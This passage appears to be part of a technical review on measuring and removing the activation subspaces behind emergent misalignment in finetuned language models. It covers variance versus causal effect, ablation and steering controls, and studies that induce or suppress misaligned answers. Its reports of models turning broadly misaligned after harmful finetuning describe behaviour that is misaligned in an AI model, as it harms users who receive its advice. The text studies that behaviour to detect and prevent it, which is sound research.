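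The same gap affects evidence from weights. According to Nadaf's summary, Arturi and co-workers reported in 2025 that different narrow tasks that cause emergent misalignment update overlapping low-rank subspaces of a model's parameters. This overlap may not come from a common harmful trait, because Kaushik and colleagues also found a shared subspace among 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task from a general instruction dataset. At every layer, 16 or fewer directions held most of the variance.

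Adapters rebuilt from these directions performed well, including on tasks left out when finding the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did far worse. If adapters for hundreds of ordinary tasks share a few directions, overlap among harmful adapters is expected. It is more useful to test whether harmful adapters overlap more with each other than with harmless adapters of the same rank, trained on the same base model.

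Kaushik and colleagues also report shared subspaces for complete models, including 50 finetuned versions of LLaMA3-8B. That result is a weaker baseline for finetuning because models finetuned from the same starting point share pretrained weights, and their centering, which subtracts one average per coordinate, leaves most of those weights in place. Adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the change made by finetuning.

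### A report of nearly perpendicular directions

A draft analysis on an online forum reached the opposite conclusion about emergent misalignment. It compared steering vectors from six finetuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two were trained on bad medical advice in separate projects, and the other four on risky financial advice, extreme sports, profanity and malicious behavior. The two medical vectors had a cosine of 0.853, and the finance and sports vectors had a cosine of 0.746. But the angle between the average medical vector and the average of the profanity and malicious vectors was 100.2°, which the analysis took as strong evidence of independent mechanisms.

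Much of this is compatible with Nadaf's results. Both analyses found that finance and sports were similar, and Nadaf did not study profanity, which is closer to a change of style than to bad advice. They conflict on medicine. The forum analysis found that the medical vectors had cosines near zero or below with the finance and sports vectors, whereas Nadaf's index of 0.90 covers all three subjects. The two analyses used base models of different families and sizes and extracted the vectors differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

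The baselines do not resolve the conflict, because the forum analysis judged its angles by fixed cut-offs. An angle of 100.2° has a cosine of −0.18. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, that is 11 standard deviations below zero, so the vectors would be clearly opposed rather than independent. At a participation ratio of 10, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of greater magnitude than this. Neither interpretation shows that the behaviors use separate mechanisms.

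Comparing one vector per model also doesn't show whether the behaviors share a subspace. If each behavior can vary anywhere in the same plane, their subspaces are identical, even if their average directions are perpendicular (a cosine of zero).

A better test would use one base model and one extraction method, with several training seeds for each subject and a harmless version of every dataset. Agreement between seeds would give a realistic ceiling for similarity between subjects, as the 0.853 between the two medical vectors does in the forum analysis. If bad medical and bad financial advice produced more similar shifts than good medical and good financial advice, the extra similarity would be evidence of a component specific to harmful advice.

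## What interventions show that variance cannot

Two behaviors can share a subspace even if the model does not use it to produce either of them. A component can also predict a behavior without causing it. Pan and colleagues' shift components predicted refusal, but testing whether the components cause it requires an intervention. The variance along a direction is a poor predictor of what intervening on it will do.

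### Why variance and effect on the output differ

Let $h$ be an activation and $o$ the model's logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, analyze steering with a first-order approximation. If the activation changes by a small vector $\delta$, the logits change by

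$$\Delta o \approx J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of $h$. For a direction $v$ of length one, $\|Jv\|$ measures how sensitive the later layers are to that direction.

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, which moves the logits by about $\alpha\|Jv\|$. One way to remove a direction is to replace each activation's coordinate along it with the average coordinate. This typically changes the activation by $\sqrt{\lambda_v}$, where $\lambda_v$ is the variance along $v$, so it moves the logits by about $\sqrt{\lambda_v}\,\|Jv\|$. A spectrum gives $\lambda_v$ but not the sensitivity $\|Jv\|$.

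Suppose the later layers are 100 times more sensitive to a quiet direction than to a loud one.

| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Effect of removing it | Effect of adding 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 900 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The high-variance direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, but removing the low-variance direction has more than three times the effect of removing the high-variance one. The example also shows that removing a sensitive direction has little effect when activations hardly vary along it, even though adding a large multiple of it can have a large effect. This may be why Shah and colleagues could remove 55 probe directions from Llama with almost no effect, although steering along the dominant one changed Llama's answers.

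### Features that a network learns equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed how large the gap can be in networks whose task they fully controlled. They trained small four-layer networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even on lists they had not seen. The two features therefore had the same role at the last hidden layer, each determining one output.

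They measured a feature's strength as the share of the variance in that layer that a linear regression could predict from the feature's value. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), who discuss these experiments for neuroscientists in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. Someone who saw just this plot could easily conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

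The network can still use both features equally well because its final weights can compensate for the difference in variance. If one feature has a tenth of the other's variance, its standard deviation is about 3.2 times smaller, so weights about 3.2 times as large give it the same influence on the output.

Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of it came from the order of learning, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spread its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. A feature's share of the variance also depended on how common it was in the training data and, in transformers, on its position in the output. These biases were widespread, although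 some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them.

Harmful finetuning comes late in a model's training and uses relatively little data. If the same biases apply, a harmful behavior could account for little of the variance even when the model has learned it thoroughly. This extrapolates from small networks, but it is a reason not to expect the top components to contain the behavior.

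### Keeping 95% of the variance

In language models, researchers can test the importance of the top components by discarding all the others. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a model compression study from the company fraQtl AI Research, did this in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2. It measured perplexity (lower is better), which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

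| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance matters, because discarding it triples the perplexity.

Salfati explains this by defining importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, which is close to the first-order result above, except that sensitivity would be squared there. But Salfati also reports that sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions. If so, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and eight components should have been nearly enough. Massive activations are a better explanation, because they account for nearly all of GPT-2's variance.

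Measurements by Delisle and Tan at the University of Chicago support this. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the first 65 components accounted for about 98% of the variance, close to Salfati's figure for 64, but for less than half of the variation outside the first component.

Salfati also compared the 128 highest-variance directions in a middle layer of Mistral 7B with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output, and found a 4% overlap. This is weaker evidence than the projection test because two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, and the method used to find the predictive directions largely ignores how much variance each one has. The comparison also measures only prediction and doesn't test the effect of changing the activations.

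Delisle and Tan ran an academic counterpart to the projection test that removed only the first component. They replaced every token's coordinate along it with the overall average in one version, and with the average for the token's position in the text in another. The table gives the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

| Model | Share of first component | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for position | Random direction removed |
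|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the average for each position worked almost as well as the original value, so position alone determined nearly everything useful about a component with 97% of the variance. The loss rose sharply when the overall average replaced the usual value at the first token, so the models did need that value. In Qwen, massive activations also occur at varying positions later in the text, so an average for each position could not reproduce them.

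The damage from removing a component therefore depends on what replaces it. If a researcher deleted this component from a misaligned Qwen model and the harmful answers stopped, they might have stopped only because the model no longer wrote sensible text.

A top component can also affect a part of the output other than the behavior being studied. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at a selected layer mainly changed the format of the answers, and 87% of responses kept their meaning. Barez and colleagues describe benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at steering models and detecting concepts. Explained variance can also misrank reconstructions of the activations by how well they preserve the model's predictions. In *ReSAE* (2026), a new type of sparse autoencoder explained less variance than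 the standard type but preserved predictions better when its reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers.

### How to test a proposed subspace

Researchers can test a subspace by removing it or by injecting it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, removal replaces each activation with

$$h - QQ^\top h.$$

Removing a subspace tests whether the behavior depends on it. Injection tests whether the subspace is enough to produce the behavior, by steering with a direction from it, usually in a model that does not show the behavior. Both tests have to use the subspace itself. Gulati and Raval, for example, steered with the mean shift, which does not test their ten components.

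Each test needs controls, because changing activations at all can change behavior.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove a random subspace of equal rank | Removing any few directions has this effect |
| Remove an unrelated subspace that holds equal variance | Removing that much of the activation has this effect |
| Inject an unrelated vector of equal length | Any push of that size has this effect |
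| Measure the coherence of the answers | Harmful answers became rare because the text broke down |
| Test unrelated abilities | The change damaged the model in general |

Removing a random subspace of equal rank is a weak control for removing a proposed subspace, because it can delete much less of the activation. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional activation space contains on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length. If the proposed subspace contains 5%, removing it deletes 64 times as much. This is probably why random directions were too weak a control for Punglia and colleagues' language subspace.

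A control with the same variance as the target subspace is easy to build. If the target holds 5% of the variance and an ordinary component outside it holds 20%, a vector at 60° to that component, with the rest of its length in random low-variance directions, holds about a quarter of the 20%, or 5%. Researchers can make more controls by changing the random directions. They should first exclude tokens with massive activations, since the ordinary component could otherwise be the massive activation that the model depends on.

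In injection experiments, a random vector of equal length can be too weak a control, because later layers may be less sensitive to random directions than to directions found in real activations. Minder and colleagues used a stricter control, the difference between two real activations.

Checks on other abilities matter because removing a feature can do a lot of damage even if the feature doesn't control the behavior being studied. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of sparse autoencoders by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. They then tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. This never worked in Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded features aligned with the first principal component and chose five from the 50 most damaging of the rest, it worked 32% of the time.

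### Removing the persona subspace during finetuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf applied both tests to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The subspace had up to four dimensions at each of three middle layers (18, 24 and 30). Nadaf extracted it from the original model before any harmful finetuning, so it could not be a by-product of that training.

For the removal test, Nadaf finetuned the model on risky financial advice and projected the subspace out of every activation at those layers throughout training. Nadaf then switched the projection off for the evaluation. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

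Ordinary finetuning produced 27.7% misaligned answers. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, none of the 2,100 answers were misaligned, and average coherence rose from 86 to 96. Removing a random subspace of equal rank gave a rate of 27.5%. The rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf took the model's assistant direction out of the persona subspace before removing the subspace. This was to test whether the removal worked by disturbing the assistant persona, since the subspace partly overlapped the assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565.

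The random control shows that removing four arbitrary directions does not produce the result. But as Nadaf acknowledges, it does not control for how much of the activation is removed. The persona subspace holds much more of the activation than a random one, so removing an unrelated subspace that holds as much might also have disrupted the finetuning. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and reused it for all three training seeds.

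A more serious problem is that the model finetuned with the projection did not learn the narrow behavior, giving risky financial advice, either. It never gave such advice, whereas the model did so 90.2% of the time after ordinary finetuning. Because the model had not learned to give bad advice, it had nothing to generalize, so the experiment cannot show that the subspace is specific to *broad* misalignment. Removing the subspace might also have stopped the model from representing bad characters in general.

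A harmless finetune under the same projection kept its trained behavior 100% of the time. This does not establish that the model could still learn, because Nadaf measured the narrow behavior with the same alignment score as the broad one. An intervention that made all answers look aligned would give the harmful finetune 0% and the harmless one 100%, whatever the models had learned. A separate test of whether the models had learned their training tasks would avoid this problem.

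Switching the projection off for the evaluation allows another explanation. Training might have produced harmful behavior that appears only while the subspace is missing, and restoring the subspace would then hide it. Evaluating the same model with the projection left on would test this.

Removing the subspace was much less effective after training. When Nadaf finetuned the model normally and projected the subspace out only while it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17–52%). Projecting out the random subspace had almost no effect. The subspace therefore seems important for learning the behavior. The smaller effect after training could mean that a trained model can express much of the behavior in other ways, or just that the later projection is a weaker intervention.

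### Injecting the persona direction

For the injection test, Nadaf added a multiple of the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the model without finetuning, at each of the three layers. A dose of 0.30 means the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Dose | Misaligned, persona direction | Coherent, persona direction | Misaligned, random vector | Coherent, random vector |
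|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

At a dose of 0.30, the model was more misaligned than the finetuned one, and nearly all of its answers were still coherent. It appears to recover at 0.50 only because fewer than one answer in twenty met the coherence requirement. Of those that did, 87% were misaligned.

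The last row also suggests that disruption alone does not explain the misalignment. The persona direction clearly disrupts the model more than a random vector of equal length does, so comparing them at equal length cannot rule out that explanation. But at 0.50 the random vector reduced coherence more than the persona direction did at 0.30, and it still produced only 1.6% misaligned answers. The injection result is therefore stronger evidence than the removal result that this direction has a particular connection to misalignment.

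Both results come from one model, finetuned with low-rank adapters. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt projected out a persona direction while finetuning models of two other sizes, and that misalignment fell in both. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, they found that steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that subtracting a fixed amount pushes the activations past zero and that training then compensates. Projection and subtraction can therefore have opposite effects, even with the same direction.

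### Nearly perpendicular directions with the same effect

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether removing a direction found in one misaligned model also reduces misalignment in others. They finetuned the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, using rank-1 adapters at only nine layers. They computed the direction by subtracting the model's average activation over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Removing this direction lowered misalignment in that model from 11.25% to about 1%. In a model finetuned on extreme sports advice, with 336 adapters of higher rank, removing the same direction lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

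They also trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter. The vector this adapter adds to the residual stream also causes misalignment, but its cosine similarity with the mean-difference direction at the same layer is only 0.04.

A first-order calculation shows how this is possible. Let $s$ be a score for the behavior, such as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. Adding a vector $v$ changes the score by about $g^\top v$, so any vector that lies partly along $g$ changes the score. Suppose two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with $g$, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine with each other is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Both raise the score, although each has to be five times as long as a vector along $g$ to raise it by the same amount.

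The same calculation limits how many such vectors can exist. If $n$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors each have cosine $c$ with $g$, then $nc^2 \leq 1$. With $c = 0.2$, up to 25 perpendicular vectors can produce a behavior that depends on just one direction. Counting independent steering vectors can therefore greatly overstate how many dimensions a behavior has.

Soligo and colleagues found some evidence for a shared part. When they removed the mean-difference direction from the adapter's vector, misalignment fell by 30%. The cosine between the two is 0.04, so this removed only 0.16% of the vector's squared length. Variance figures would not have shown that such a small component had so large an effect. Removing the direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, but that also deletes whatever the original model already had along it.

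Later layers probably contribute too. When Soligo and colleagues steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, much higher than the similarity between the vectors themselves. Two directions that are separate at one layer can largely merge a few layers later, so the number of dimensions can also depend on which layer the researcher measures.

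Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering results can never identify a unique direction. If $Jv_0 = 0$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations, adding $v_0$ to a steering vector leaves its first-order effect unchanged. A nonzero $v_0$ that satisfies this exactly may not exist, because $J$ has more than 100,000 rows, one per token, and only a few thousand columns. But adding a direction with a very small effect would still produce a different steering vector with nearly the same results.

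The experiments compared a mean-difference vector with a first principal component for each of five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores under the two vectors differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so the comparison is convincing only to the extent that both vectors clearly change the trait relative to the unsteered model.

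### Why removing one direction does not give the dimension

Stopping a behavior by removing a single direction does not show that the behavior is one-dimensional. When the direction is the difference between two average activations, it is always a single vector, so this method cannot find a second dimension even if one exists. Suppose misaligned answers differ from aligned ones along four separate features, always by the same amounts. The mean difference combines all four, so removing it deletes the whole shift, just as it would if there were only one feature.

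A direction can also be necessary without being the whole behavior. Suppose one direction controls whether an answer is harmful, and several others control whether it is sexist, dangerous or greedy. Removing the first stops every kind of harmful answer, even though harmful answers vary in several dimensions. Soligo and colleagues' results resemble this. They extracted separate directions for misalignment about gender, medicine and finance, and these had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.65 has about 58% of its squared length outside the general direction. When they steered the model with the gender direction, all of its misaligned answers were sexist. They caution that such directions may just combine general misalignment with a topic.

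Counting only the answers that cross a threshold can make partial removal look nearly complete. In Nadaf's injection test, lowering the dose from 0.30 to 0.20 removed a third of the added vector but 88% of the misaligned answers. A direction that accounts for only a third of a behavior's effect could therefore seem to account for nearly all of it. Average alignment scores are a better measure for this purpose because they fell more gradually with the dose.

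Nadaf's removal test deleted up to four directions per layer, while the injection test added only one. The injection test shows that one direction at each of three layers is enough to produce misalignment, but it doesn't show that the other directions have no effect. Removing one, two, three and four directions in separate runs would show how many the finetuning needs.

A researcher could count the directions that affect the score more directly by computing its gradient $g$ for many prompts and decomposing the gradients instead of the activations. If the gradients all point the same way, the score depends on one direction at that layer, at least for small changes. If they spread over ten directions, removing any single direction would leave other ways to change the score. The gradient spectrum would need its own baseline, such as the gradients of a harmless score computed the same way.

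Even a correct count may not last if training continues. Nadaf cites work by Chen et al. in which penalizing a trait's direction failed because training produced the same trait through other directions. Nadaf also tried to remove the persona subspace from a finetuned model's weights. The edited model became misaligned again at the same injection dose as before, and when Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have removed.
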